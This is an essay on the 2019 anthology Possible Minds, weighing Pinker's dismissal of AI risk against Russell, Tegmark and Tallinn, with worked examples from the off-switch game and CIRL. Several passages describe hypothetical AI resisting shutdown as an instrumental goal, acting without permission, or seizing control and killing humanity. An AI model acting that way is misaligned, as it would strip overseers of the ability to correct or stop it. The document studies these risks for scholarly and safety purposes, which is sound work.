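# Steven Pinker against Stuart Russell, Jaan Tallinn and Max Tegmark on AI risk in the anthology Possible Minds (2019)

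## The book, Wiener's warning and the reviews

*Possible Minds: Twenty-Five Ways of Looking at AI*, published by Penguin Press in February 2019, is a collection of 25 short essays on artificial intelligence (AI) and its possible consequences, edited by the literary agent John Brockman. Its contributors range from computer scientists and physicists to an art historian. Brockman offered them a common starting point, the warnings about learning machines that the mathematician Norbert Wiener published in 1950. Some contributors thought those warnings had become urgent. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, the physicist Max Tegmark and the programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn held that machines more capable than people could take control of the future from humans, or kill everyone. The roboticist Anca Dragan wrote about the unsolved problem of getting machines to do what people want. The psychologist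 Steven Pinker thought the fears of takeover and extinction were groundless.

A few terms recur throughout the dispute. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine able to do any cognitive task at least as well as people, a definition that follows Tegmark's almost word for word. A superintelligence is a machine far more capable than people across the abilities that matter for achieving its goals. Value alignment means making the objective a machine pursues match what people actually want. The control problem is how people can keep authority over machines more capable than themselves. A machine that obeys a badly worded order is under control but still misaligned. An existential risk is a risk that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose control over its future. In his essay for the book, *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker doubts that general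 intelligence is a coherent concept.

### How Brockman put the book together

Brockman runs Edge.org, an online salon for scientists. His interest in Wiener goes back to 1966, when the composer John Cage handed him a copy of Wiener's *Cybernetics* at a dinner. He didn't read *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener's version for general readers, until the spring of 2016, and he was shocked by its foresight. That September he brought some of the eventual contributors together at a hotel in Washington, Connecticut. Dinners and discussions followed in London and in Cambridge, Massachusetts, along with a public event at London's City Hall. He commissioned the essays separately and let each author decide whether to mention Wiener. To set the tone, he asked them to think about Wallace Stevens's poem "Thirteen Ways of Looking at a Blackbird" and the parable of the blind men and the elephant, in which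 each man feels a different part of the animal and none can describe the whole.

Brockman tells this history in his introduction, which is online in Epstein Exposed's *Deep Thinking* (2025), a copy of the pre-publication manuscript under its working title. The US House Oversight Committee released the manuscript in November 2025. Quotations from Brockman, Russell, Tegmark and Tallinn follow the manuscript's wording. The passages that reviewers quote from the printed book differ only slightly from it (Tallinn's "technological unemployment" became "unemployment"). Pinker has posted the published version of his essay.

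Russell's essay comes third in the book, Tegmark's eighth, Tallinn's ninth, Pinker's tenth and Dragan's thirteenth. Pinker's essay is not a rebuttal of Tegmark's or Tallinn's text, but it reads like one because it comes directly after them and both men think AI might wipe out humanity. Pinker refers to "several contributors" who amplify Wiener's worries and names none of them. Tegmark mentions "some of the authors in this volume" who think AGI too hard to build within a century, and he doesn't name them either. Russell does respond to a fellow contributor, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, but in a footnote that quotes a post on Brooks's website. Many of the contributors did meet as a group. The photograph in Edge's *The Possible Minds Conference* shows eleven of the 25, but not Pinker, Russell, Tegmark, Tallinn or Dragan. So if one of them doesn't address another's argument, that isn't evidence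 of having no answer to it.

The publisher nonetheless marketed the book as a contest. In its blurb, Penguin Random House (2020) promises a "collision between opposing perspectives", with Russell, Tallinn and Tegmark "deeply concerned" on one side and Brooks, the philosopher Daniel Dennett and Pinker on the other. This division oversimplifies Brooks's and Dennett's views. Brooks finds the present situation "much more pernicious" than Wiener's worst fears, and his concern is what companies do with people's data. Dennett recommends building intelligent tools rather than artificial conscious agents, which does not imply that nothing can go wrong. Of the three, only Pinker rejects the fears outright, so his essay is the natural one to set against those of Russell, Tallinn and Tegmark.

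### What Wiener wrote

Wiener taught mathematics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology from 1919. During the Second World War he worked on predicting the path of aircraft for anti-aircraft guns, and afterwards he gave the name cybernetics to the general study of control and communication in animals and machines. Its central idea is feedback, which means steering a system by comparing its present state with a goal and correcting the difference. The classic example is James Watt's governor for the steam engine. When the engine runs too fast, spinning weights swing outward and close the throttle, and when it slows, they drop and open it again. A person reaching for a cup relies on the same kind of loop. Wiener thought feedback also described societies, which stay in order as long as information about what is going wrong reaches the people who can correct it.

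He set this out for the public in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950). The first edition was openly political. Wiener called it a protest against the "inhuman use of human beings", attacked organisations in which all orders come from above and none return, and warned of a new fascism based on machines that govern. The 1954 edition is milder. It lacks the original closing chapter, "Voices of Rigidity", and Wiener reorganised it around the influence of statistical physics on modern thought. Brockman attributes the change to pressure from Wiener's peers. Steve Heims, who wrote a double biography of Wiener and the mathematician John von Neumann, gives a less dramatic account in his introduction to a 1989 reprint. He writes that the political climate of the McCarthy years gave a publisher reason to prefer another focus, and that Wiener, busy with a lecture tour of India and several other projects,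 paid little attention to the revision.

The book's most quoted passage is about a djinnee, the genie in the bottle. Folk tales teach that a person with three wishes should be careful what he wishes for. Wiener wrote that a machine that learns is like the djinnee because it will "in no way be obliged" to decide as people would have, or in a way they could accept. He argued that people should let such a machine direct their conduct only after examining the laws by which it acts.

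Ten years later, Wiener had an example to work from. His *Science* paper *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) described programs that played checkers. A simple program scores each possible move using fixed weights for pieces gained, mobility and other factors. A learning program periodically reviews the record of past games, works out which weights would have correlated best with winning, and plays on with those. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, such a program could beat the person who wrote it. He concluded that it had escaped from its maker's "completely effective control", because nobody had chosen the strategy it now followed.

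The paper then makes an argument about feedback. People control a machine by watching what it does and stepping in when it goes wrong, which works only if they can see the error and act before the damage is done. If the machine is fast and its operators no longer follow its reasoning, they can do neither, and the power to stop it is little help because nobody knows when to use it. Wiener compared this to ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles are sound but he cannot stand because his body sends back no information about its position. In his other examples, a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable stock before he learned that he should have stopped it, and a machine trained on war games could sacrifice national survival to win on points if the rules for scoring victory differed from what the country wanted.

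Russell took his title from a sentence in which Wiener warned that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they should make certain beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they truly want. When Russell quotes the sentence, he keeps the condition but leaves out Wiener's reason for it, which was that the action is too "fast and irrevocable" for anyone to gather the facts in time. The omission matters a little because Russell's essay relies more on another reason, that a capable machine would resist interference.

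### One author, two morals

Pinker, Russell, Tallinn and Tegmark all quote the djinnee sentence, but they disagree about what else in Wiener is important. Russell thinks the line about purpose identifies the source of existential risk from superintelligent machines. Pinker treats the djinnee as an early example of what he calls tech prophecy, warnings that technology will bring catastrophe as punishment for society's failings. He ends with a different sentence of Wiener's, which says that the machine's danger to society comes "from what man makes of it". He finds two themes in Wiener, a defence of the open society and a dread of runaway technology, and thinks the first answers the second, because a society with working feedback can make its machines serve human purposes.

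Pinker's reading of the 1950 book has much to support it, and his opponents partly accept it. Russell says that Wiener thought the machines of the near future were far too limited to take control themselves, and feared that elites would use them to reduce everyone else to "cogs and levers and rods". Tallinn agrees that Wiener "primarily warned of the social risks", but considers this a flaw in the warning. Pinker and Tallinn therefore largely agree about what Wiener feared most, but disagree about whether he was right to rank his fears that way.

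Wiener's 1960 paper is harder for Pinker to answer, and he does not quote its sentence about purpose. His confidence rests on feedback, with engineers testing machines, people learning from accidents and regulators responding. The paper concerns the case in which feedback comes too late, and pointing to the general power of feedback cannot settle that case. Pinker needs a reason to think that people will keep noticing errors in time even when machines outpace them. He offers some, Russell disputes them, and much of their disagreement is about whether those reasons hold.

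### What the reviewers made of it

The trade press reviewed the book warmly. Kirkus told readers they would not find a better introduction, and Publishers Weekly praised the novelty of the ideas, noting that the authors agreed that the main question was what dangers AI might hold but disagreed on the answers. In *Foreign Affairs*, the journalist Kenneth Cukier called the book "a fascinating map of AI's likely future", a phrase Brockman reprints, and wrote that it showed both respect for the human mind and humility about its limits.

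Kelsey Piper was less comfortable with so much disagreement. On 2 March 2019 she reviewed the book for *Vox* together with *Architects of Intelligence*, Martin Ford's collection of interviews with AI researchers. Edge's *How will AI change our lives?* (2019) reproduces her opening, where she calls herself "intrigued, fascinated, and alarmed in turn". Her alarm was as much about the experts as about AI. In passages that Mind Matters' *Artificial Intelligence* (2019) quotes, she writes that nearly everyone in the two books considers the questions of when general AI will arrive and whether it will be dangerous critically important, but that they disagree about almost everything else, including basic definitions. Expert estimates of its arrival ranged from 20 years to two centuries. At best, she wrote, these were blind men grasping at one elephant. At worst they were walking into "a deadly mistake",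 because each of them failed to treat the others' very different expectations as a reason for concern.

Brockman had used that same elephant to excuse his contributors' partial views. Piper objects that partial views are tolerable only if the people holding them compare them, which the format did not require. Her objection applies to both sides, since a contributor who is sure of disaster has as much reason to doubt himself when colleagues disagree as one who is sure of safety. It probably counts more against the confident optimist, though, because uncertainty about whether a machine could escape control is itself a reason for some precaution.

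AI was changing quickly, which made disagreement about its future worse. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, whom Edge quotes on its conference page, was puzzled by how often people spoke of what AI "is" and "cannot do", when the new AI was less than ten years old and such remarks went out of date almost immediately. Several of the essays, including Pinker's, contain remarks like these.

In *Nature Machine Intelligence* in August 2019, Indrė Žliobaitė argued that the contributors should pay more attention to energy. The geneticist George Church gives some figures in his essay. Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, drew 85,000 watts, more than 4,000 times the roughly 20 watts a human brain uses. The comparison is a fair reminder that machine intelligence takes energy, but it describes one machine from 2011 and doesn't show how much power later machines must use.

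The most hostile review came from the philosopher Evan Selinger in the *Los Angeles Review of Books*. In *Why Technologists Fail to Think of Moderation as a Virtue* (2019), he argued that the book neglects corporate power. In a sentence that downes.ca quotes, he wrote that the contributors "mostly underplay or quickly move past the supersized consequences of supersized corporate ambitions". Selinger thought that long before any machine escapes control, companies and governments will have decided how AI enters people's lives, and small consumer choices will have made those decisions hard to undo. He regretted that Brockman had not prioritized political economy when choosing authors. He also found Pinker and Tallinn naive in similar ways, Pinker about rational argument and Tallinn about spreading the message of AI risk.

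This goes somewhat too far as a description of the book's contents. The inventor Danny Hillis devotes his essay to corporations and states as "hybrid superintelligences" with goals of their own, and Tallinn names corporate profit as a leading motive for denying the risk. But the book offers few proposals for limiting that power, and Selinger's complaint about Tallinn is correct on this point.

Selinger also repeated an explanation from the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, whose stories he reviewed alongside the book. Chiang thinks technology billionaires imagine a superintelligence stopping at nothing because that is how they run their own companies. This may well explain why the fear appeals to certain people, but it has no bearing on whether a machine with the wrong objective would be dangerous. It also doesn't fit Wiener, who refused corporate and military money on ethical grounds, as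 Selinger points out, but voiced the same fear.

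## Pinker's case that the fears are groundless

Pinker had already made his main arguments about AI in *Enlightenment Now*, his 2018 book in defence of progress. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson disputed four of them in *Review of Steven Pinker's Enlightenment Now*. In the essay for Brockman, Pinker makes his arguments part of a broader claim about what drives history.

### Ideas as causes

Pinker begins with an idea he ranks among the greatest in history, that knowledge, reason and purpose need no soul or special living substance. On this view, knowledge consists of patterns in matter that correspond to states of the world. Reasoning is a physical process that transforms those patterns while preserving that correspondence, and purpose is control through feedback. He credits Alan Turing and von Neumann with explaining reasoning and Wiener with explaining purpose. His main argument against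 an AI takeover is that people confuse reasoning with purpose.

Like Wiener, Pinker then extends feedback to societies, where laws, customs and media carry it. An idea is a pattern in people's brains that they pass on to one another, so it can cause events as physically as the weather can. Pinker concludes that the prophets of doom all leave out this cause. He calls their mistake technological determinism, the view that technology, rather than ideas and institutions, decides how history goes. He thinks an open society will notice that a machine is doing harm and will change the machine or the rules for using it. In his view, the prophets either forget that its institutions exist or "drastically underestimate their causal potency". He adds that the numbers 1984 and 2001 are good reminders of how their predictions turn out.

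This doesn't establish his conclusion, because ideas that can steer technology may still steer it badly or too late. Pinker himself allows that badly calibrated feedback can send a society into "unpredictable lurches and oscillations". His case therefore depends heavily on his two examples, surveillance and AI.

### Surveillance

In 1976 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum warned a class of graduate students, Pinker among them, not to work on speech recognition, saying its only conceivable use was government eavesdropping. Pinker, who calls himself an outspoken civil libertarian, says he isn't worried about this kind of technology. He thinks norms and institutions, rather than technology, explain almost all the variation in freedom of thought across time and countries.

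He argues that technology does not drive repression, because Western societies have not become steadily less free as their technology advanced. Societies that wrote with quills burned heretics and guillotined Enlightenment thinkers. Britain jailed the philosopher Bertrand Russell for his pacifism when the wireless was the most advanced technology. In the 1950s, when computers filled whole rooms, hundreds of liberal American writers and scholars suffered professionally for their views. In the hyperconnected present, comedians insult the president on television every night, and 18 percent of social science professors are Marxists. The Western states with the most advanced technology also score best on democracy and human rights, while many technologically backward dictatorships score worst.

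Pinker explains the pattern by arguing that police don't need computers to find dissidents. Dissidents who want influence must reach many people, through pamphlets or in cafés, and police can trace them through the network that spreads their message. A dictator can make this easier by punishing anyone who fails to denounce a neighbour. Rich democracies have long been able to put a connected camera in every bar and bedroom, but haven't. Pinker sees more danger in political correctness and in vague criminal laws, under which, according to the civil libertarian Harvey Silverglate, every American unknowingly commits three felonies a day. He also blames some surveillance on predictions of technological disaster, since panic about suitcase bombs pushes governments to look busy by collecting phone records.

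Selinger called this a caricature of what critics of surveillance worry about. He relied on a report by Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union, *The Dawn of Robot Surveillance*, which describes a move from storing footage to analysing it automatically in real time. Somebody has to watch the video from an ordinary camera, so the number of people a state can follow is limited by the size of its staff. Software that interprets video as it arrives removes much of that limit and can alert the authorities as soon as it classes someone as suspicious. Stanley compares the change to a phase transition in physics.

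The objection is only to what Pinker infers from his history. That history covers centuries in which surveillance required human watchers, so it can't show what happens once surveillance no longer requires them. He writes that democratic governments lack "the will and the means" to force surveillance on an unruly public, but automation is one way to get the means. In a December 2023 Quillette interview, *There’s Nothing Mystical About the Idea that Ideas Change History*, he similarly said that tribal chiefs were never totalitarians because "they didn't have the means of enforcing complete control". Those means include clerks and soldiers as well as machines. Still, if a lack of means held chiefs back, it is hard to see why better means should make almost no difference to a modern police state.

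The comparison between countries is weak for a separate reason. Wealth tends to come with both democracy and advanced technology, so their appearing together is weak evidence of what the technology does. A one-party state near the technological frontier would test the claim. China is the obvious example, and Pinker's essay doesn't mention it.

Pinker could reply to Selinger with examples from Selinger's own review, in which Selinger praises San Francisco, Oakland and Somerville for banning facial recognition software. Those bans are the kind of feedback Pinker describes, in which citizens dislike what a technology is doing and their governments restrict it. Pinker could add that a state that uses video analysis against its critics has already lost the norms that protected them. Selinger's argument is also a forecast, and it includes no measurement of how automated surveillance has affected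 dissent anywhere.

Selinger's better point is that the technology also changes the norms. He argues that people who use facial recognition to unlock a phone or tag photographs get used to it, and then find it harder to care when the police use it too. If he is right, Pinker can't treat norms as an independent check on the technology. Pinker is probably correct that institutions determine whether a free country spies on its dissidents, but he gives much less support for the claim that technology hardly affects how thoroughly an unfree country can do so.

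### Why a machine would not take over

Pinker distinguishes two fears about AI and calls both "chimerical". In the older one, computers enslave people out of a drive for domination. In the newer one, they do it by accident, while single-mindedly pursuing a goal that people gave them.

The older fear, as Pinker reconstructs it, is that a machine smarter than humans would tame or exterminate us, as humans have done to animals and technologically advanced societies have done to less advanced ones. He replies that this confuses intelligence with motivation. Intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal, but the goal has to come from somewhere else. As he puts it, "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." Humans have both because natural selection is a competition, and it built brains that use reasoning to dominate rivals and amass resources. Engineered systems didn't evolve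 that way. Pinker's logic is sound, and it answers the fear of a machine that, like a film villain, wants power for its own sake. It doesn't cover a machine that seeks control merely as a means to some harmless goal, which is the case that worries Russell.

Pinker next rejects the idea that intelligence is a single quantity that a machine could have more and more of. He calls intelligence "a contraption of gadgets", a set of modules that each hold knowledge about how to pursue particular goals in a particular domain. People are equipped to find food, make friends and bring up children, while computers can recognise faces, simulate the climate or sort millions of accounting records. Because these problems need different knowledge, Pinker considers it nonsensical to ask when AI will exceed "human-level intelligence".

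Pinker also argues that a machine could not become omniscient just by thinking. He compares the AGI of the doom scenarios to Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that knows the position and momentum of every particle and calculates the future from them. A real system has to learn about the world one domain at a time, by forming explanations and testing them, and the tests take as long as the events they depend on. Faster chips don't change that, and neither does reading the whole internet, because "Big Data is still finite data". This is his reply to the scenario in which an AI rewrites itself so quickly that nobody has time to react. The argument does put a limit on speed, but it doesn't establish how far above human performance that limit lies.

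Pinker also thought his contemporaries were taking AI hype too seriously. He wrote that the systems of 2019 could only map well-defined inputs to well-defined outputs, and only when the setting didn't change, the training set was enormous, success could be measured immediately, and the problem required no stepwise or abstract reasoning. He called each one an "idiot savant" and said none had "made a move toward taking over the lab". Unlike the rest of his case, this part described the technology of the day, and it is now out of date. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2026) mentions that an unreleased OpenAI model recently solved Navier-Stokes, a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow.

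Finally, Pinker argues that even an AI that wanted power would be "an impotent brain in a vat" without human cooperation. To improve itself, it would need faster processors, the infrastructure to support them and robots to act through, and it could get these only if people worked to give it control of much of the engineered world. He grants that someone can always imagine a malevolent, tamperproof Doomsday Computer, but his advice is not to build one.

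### Misalignment and the safety record

Pinker then lists the standard stories about value alignment. An AI told to maintain the water level behind a dam floods a town. One told to make paper clips turns all the matter it can reach into paper clips, including human bodies. One told to make people happy puts them all on dopamine drips or, if it learned about happiness from pictures of smiling faces, tiles the galaxy with tiny smileys.

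He calls these stories "self-refuting" because they depend on two premises. The first is that humans are gifted enough to design an all-knowing, all-powerful AI, yet foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing how it works. The second is that the AI is brilliant enough to transmute elements and rewire brains, yet so dim that it wreaks havoc through elementary misunderstandings. He rejects the second premise because he thinks the ability to choose the action that best satisfies conflicting goals "is intelligence", not an extra that engineers might forget to install, and so is the ability to work out what a speaker intends from the context.

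"Self-refuting" is too strong for the premise about the designers. It may be unlikely that talented engineers would skip a test, but it isn't contradictory. The premise about the machine is closer to a contradiction, but only if a system that understands what people meant will also act on it. Aaronson noticed that this assumption fits badly with Pinker's separation of intelligence from motivation.

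Pinker supports only his last argument about AI with measurements. At the start of the 20th century, Western societies tolerated shocking rates of death and injury at work, at home and on the roads. As they came to value life more, governments and engineers used accident statistics to guide countless regulations and design changes. Death rates from such accidents have fallen by more than 95 percent, and often by 99 percent, since peaking in the first half of the century. Pinker takes absurdly cautious rules, such as the one against using a mobile phone near a petrol pump, as further proof of how obsessed with safety these societies have become. He expects engineers to build AI in the same way, step by step, with testing before use and constant adjustment afterwards.

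The improvement is real and very large, but it came from counting accidents after they happened, and each accident was small enough for everyone else to learn from. The record is a guide to AI only if AI's worst failures will also be small enough to learn from.

### What Pinker has said since

In June 2022 Pinker returned to the subject on Aaronson's blog. *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022) contains an essay by Pinker, Aaronson's response and Pinker's reply. They debated whether larger models like GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained to continue text, would approach general intelligence. Pinker thought the concept of general intelligence was meaningless. He defined intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment, and inferred that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. He therefore expected the future to bring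 "just better and better gadgets".

Aaronson had no definition of superintelligence, so he gave an example, a simulation of Albert Einstein's brain running a thousand times faster. Pinker replied that the space of possible scientific theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so a thousandfold speedup would barely help the search, and that experiments would still take time. Aaronson answered that a simulated Einstein would have Einstein's knack for finding shortcuts through that space even without the speedup. That seems right. Pinker's point about experiments remains, but waiting for them would slow the machine down without making it any less superior as a thinker.

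In a second round in July, the blogger Sarah Constantin asked Pinker why *g*, the general factor behind scores on different IQ tests, couldn't extend beyond the human range. Pinker has long defended the statistical reality of *g*, but he said that it only measures differences among people, much as an overall rating in a consumer magazine compares cars, and nobody designs a supervehicle by extrapolating the rating. He then likened superintelligence to a superpower, which anyone could define and would recognise on sight, but which wasn't therefore "coherent in the sense of being physically realizable". Aaronson (2022), in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, thought this a big departure, and he had a point, because events could refute the claim that no such machine can exist, whereas a meaningless concept can never apply to anything.

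Pinker had also become more specific about what could go wrong. The 2019 essay has no list of such dangers, but in the June exchange he named mass unemployment, systems that sort people in invidious ways and systems that bad actors use to deceive. He wrote that these dangers were "not conjectural" and that each would need its own mix of policies and patches.

His forecasts have fared less well. In 2022 he doubted that larger models would stop making the common-sense blunders that critics had found in GPT-3, and he remarked that nobody used GPT-3 to answer email or write a legal brief, except to show how well it could fake one. By the time of the Quillette interview, he accepted that language models had mastered subtle points of grammar from examples alone, which he "would have guessed is unlikely". He didn't think this made doom any more likely, and said that people who predicted doom were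 failing to multiply out the improbabilities.

Pinker also made a less noticed shift in the same interview. He said that pursuing one goal at all costs is artificial stupidity, but that it is the kind of stupidity to expect from a single neural network trained towards a single goal, whose workings no human can read. He preferred hybrid systems with explicit goals and constraints that people could inspect. In 2019 he had treated the weighing of goals as part of intelligence itself. In the interview he treated it as depending on how engineers build the system, which is closer to his opponents' view.

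The argument resumed in September 2026, when Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined, saying that debates are a spectator sport and reward zingers. He stood by his claim that "most of the doomer scenarios are preposterous", starting with the paper-clip machine. Alexander replied on 6 October that Pinker had doubted further progress in 2019, 2022 and 2023 and had been wrong each time. This is somewhat unfair, since in 2022 Pinker had answered "perhaps, though I doubt it", and had added that success wouldn't show the models were nearing AGI anyway. But that addition protects him too much, because it means no machine's performance could count against him.

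On 23 November Pinker (2026) published a much longer piece, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* It opens with *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 that Alexander co-wrote. In one of the scenario's endings, a superintelligence kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Pinker also cites Alexander's estimates that the chance of AI wiping out humanity is between one in five and one in three. Hollis Robbins (2026) satirises the quarrel in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*. In her account, Pinker dismisses such numbers as "moods with decimal points" and argues that AI's reliance on human-made chips and electricity is insurance against apocalypse, a return to the brain-in-a-vat argument. Her Pinker also lists safeguards, including liability for harm, and agrees with Alexander that AI is dangerous and needs regulation but not a ban. In 2019 Pinker had trusted a general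 culture of safety to provide such protection and had proposed no rules for AI.

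## The case for concern: Russell, Dragan, Tegmark and Tallinn

Russell and Dragan worry about machines that competently pursue a badly chosen objective, and they have worked on the same remedy. Tegmark wants people to decide what future they want before the machines arrive, and Tallinn thinks even those who take the risk seriously understate it. Neither offers a technical remedy. None of the four holds the older fear that Pinker rejects, of a machine that wants power for its own sake.

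### Russell on the wrong objective

In *The Purpose Put into the Machine*, Russell says AI researchers usually define their task as building machines that perceive their surroundings and act to maximise expected utility. Expected utility is the average score of the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely they are, and the scores come from outside the machine. Russell complains that researchers have studied how to achieve objectives but have said little about how to choose them.

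Russell calls the result the King Midas problem, after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. A machine told to cure cancer as fast as possible might experiment on the entire human population. One told to de-acidify the oceans might use up the oxygen in the atmosphere, because if its score counts only acidity, the slightest improvement is worth any amount of oxygen. An instruction that does little harm when given to a weak machine could do a great deal when given to a more capable one.

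Russell doesn't think an off switch solves this. He relies on the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's argument that a machine can't achieve its objective once it is switched off, so staying on is an instrumental goal for almost any objective. The argument assumes that the machine plans ahead and understands that people can switch it off, but not that it has a survival instinct. Those abilities were a lot to assume in 2019, but they are part of what Russell means by superintelligence.

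Russell's remedy is to look for a formal problem that a machine could solve perfectly without anyone regretting it. He proposes that the machine's task should be to satisfy people's preferences about their future lives, starting out unsure what those preferences are. Every choice that people have ever made is evidence of their preferences, but the machine never becomes completely certain of them. He rejects the obvious alternative, in which a person regularly rewards the machine for good behaviour and its task is to maximise reward, because the perfect solution is to take control of the person and force out the highest reward every time.

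### Paper clips and staples

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016), which Dragan and Russell co-wrote, formalises this idea as a game between a person and a robot. Both players receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, a machine watches someone act and infers what that person wants. In the cooperative version (CIRL), the person also has a reason to teach the robot.

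In Russell's example, a woman named Harriet collects paper clips and staples, and a robot named Robby makes them for her. She values *p* clips and *s* staples at θ*p* + (1 − θ)*s*, where θ is a number between 0 and 1. Her θ is 0.49, so a clip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51. Robby starts by treating every value of θ as equally likely. Harriet first makes two items as a demonstration: two clips, two staples or one of each. Robby can then make 90 clips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

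Harriet slightly prefers staples, so she would naturally make two staples as her demonstration. If Robby assumes that people make what they like best, he learns only that θ is below 0.5. The remaining values average 0.25. At that value, 90 staples would be worth 67.5 and the mixed batch 50, so he makes 90 staples. To Harriet they are worth 90 × 0.51 = 45.9, less than the mixed batch, which is worth 50 at any value of θ.

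She does better to make one of each. She loses 0.02 on her own two items but gains 4.1 on Robby's, because he now infers that she values the two about equally and makes 50 of each. Counting only Robby's output, the mixed batch beats 90 staples when 50 is more than 90(1 − θ), which means θ above 4/9, and it beats 90 clips when θ is below 5/9. Including Harriet's own items narrows the range very slightly. The comparison with all staples becomes 51 against 92(1 − θ), so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the range as 41/92 to 51/92.

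So a person who wants a machine to understand her should sometimes do something other than what she likes best. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves a related limit on what a machine can learn by watching. If all the best actions for a person's real goal are also best for some other goal, even a perfectly rational person can't make the machine certain of her goal just by taking one of them.

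The weakness of CIRL is that Harriet and Robby must interpret the demonstration in the same way. The solution is the best pair of strategies for players who can agree on them beforehand, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that nobody can program people to follow their half. In a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences, they found that demonstrations designed to teach worked better than those that only maximised immediate reward. But an algorithm played the human, so the experiment is no evidence that real people teach well.

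### The off-switch game

The same group then asked when a robot would let a person switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a game in which the robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose its action and let the person decide.

Suppose an action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting immediately is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot defers to someone who always judges correctly, the action goes ahead only if it is good, which is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. Deferring therefore gains 4 over acting immediately, which is the expected harm that the person prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that a robot that serves a person's interests, and thinks its action might be either good or bad for her, always does better by deferring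 to her if she is perfectly rational.

People make mistakes, though. If the person judges wrongly with probability *e*, deferring is worth 6(1 − *e*) − 4*e*, or 6 − 10*e*. That beats acting only when *e* is below 0.4, the probability that the robot's action is bad. In this example, the robot should defer only to someone who errs less often than it would by going ahead. If it were 99 percent sure the action was good, it would defer only to a person who was wrong less than 1 percent of the time.

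People would sometimes want a machine that its user can't switch off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But a machine also has less reason to accept correction as it grows more confident, and Russell's assurance that it will never be completely certain is not much protection. Designers can't simply make the machine more doubtful than the evidence justifies, because in the group's simulations that made the robot less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also finds that when people are imperfectly rational, uncertainty is necessary for a machine to leave its off switch alone.

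A more serious objection is that the machine may be uncertain about the wrong things. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives an example in which a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ and a safe one is worth 1. Here θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. Suppose that one machine in ten has a sign error and scores the risky action as 2 + 52θ, which is more than 1 whatever θ is. The machine still doesn't know θ, but nothing it could learn about θ would count against the risky action, so an order to shut down gives it no reason to stop. In 5 percent of cases, the error coincides with θ = 1 and the person loses 50. That is an average loss of 2.5 per game, when the most she can win is 2.

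Ryan Carey prefers a shutdown mechanism that overrides the machine's reasoning and is small enough for programmers to verify separately. In his example, this raises the person's average result to 0.9. The mechanism fails if the machine can avoid the button before anyone presses it, and Carey found no satisfactory way to remove its incentive to do so. A large reward for shutting down, for example, would make even a correctly programmed machine shut down. His objection is stronger than his remedy, and it is the most important objection because people need an off switch mainly when something in the machine has gone wrong.

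Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had left errors of this kind to future work. Russell's later research has not removed the difficulty and has revealed another. The original game assumed that the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-wrote, dropped that assumption.

In their example, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs the old or the new operating system, and only the assistant knows which system the deletion code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely. Matching code has a payoff of 3 on the old system and 5 on the new one. New code crashes the old system, for a payoff of −5, while old code fails harmlessly on the new system, for a payoff of −1. If the assistant always asks first, she does best by agreeing only if her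 computer runs the new system, and the average payoff is 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 7/4. So even a perfectly helpful machine serving a perfectly rational person will sometimes act without permission.

Garber and colleagues also show that giving the person more information can make the machine defer less. The problem disappears if the machine can give her all its observations, because she can then make the decision herself. Sharing everything is easy with two operating systems but hard when the machine has observed far more than she can take in. The research so far supports Russell's claim that a machine unsure of its objective has a reason to accept correction, but it falls well short of guaranteeing that the machine will do so.

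Russell acknowledges other difficulties. People are inconsistent and weak-willed, and a chess player who loses didn't want to lose, so a machine needs a good model of human error before it can infer preferences from behaviour. It also has to weigh one person's preferences against another's. Some people enjoy the suffering of others, and Russell suggests that it may be best for robots to give such preferences no weight. That is sensible, but it means designers are again choosing a purpose for the machine, which they might get wrong.

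### Dragan on robots among people

Dragan's argument in her essay, *Putting the Human into the AI Equation*, does not depend on superintelligence. She starts with the usual definition of a robot's problem, which has states, actions and rewards. For a delivery robot, states are locations, actions are movements, and the robot receives a large reward for arriving and a small penalty for every move. This definition works when engineers can separate the task from everything around it, as in classifying cells or vacuuming an empty room. Dragan argues that it fails once robots work among people, unless the definition includes those people.

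One reason is that robots have to coordinate with people. A simple robot can keep out of a person's way in a hall by treating them like a rolling ball that will keep going in the same direction. But a driver who changes lanes straightens out afterwards, and someone walking down a hall may turn into the bedroom. A car that guards against everything other drivers might do gets stuck, because every move looks too risky. Predicting what other drivers intend isn't enough either, because they respond to what the car does. Dragan wants robots to reason about this mutual influence and to make their own intentions clear. A robot with a heavy load, for example, might exaggerate its effort so that people can see it has trouble manoeuvring.

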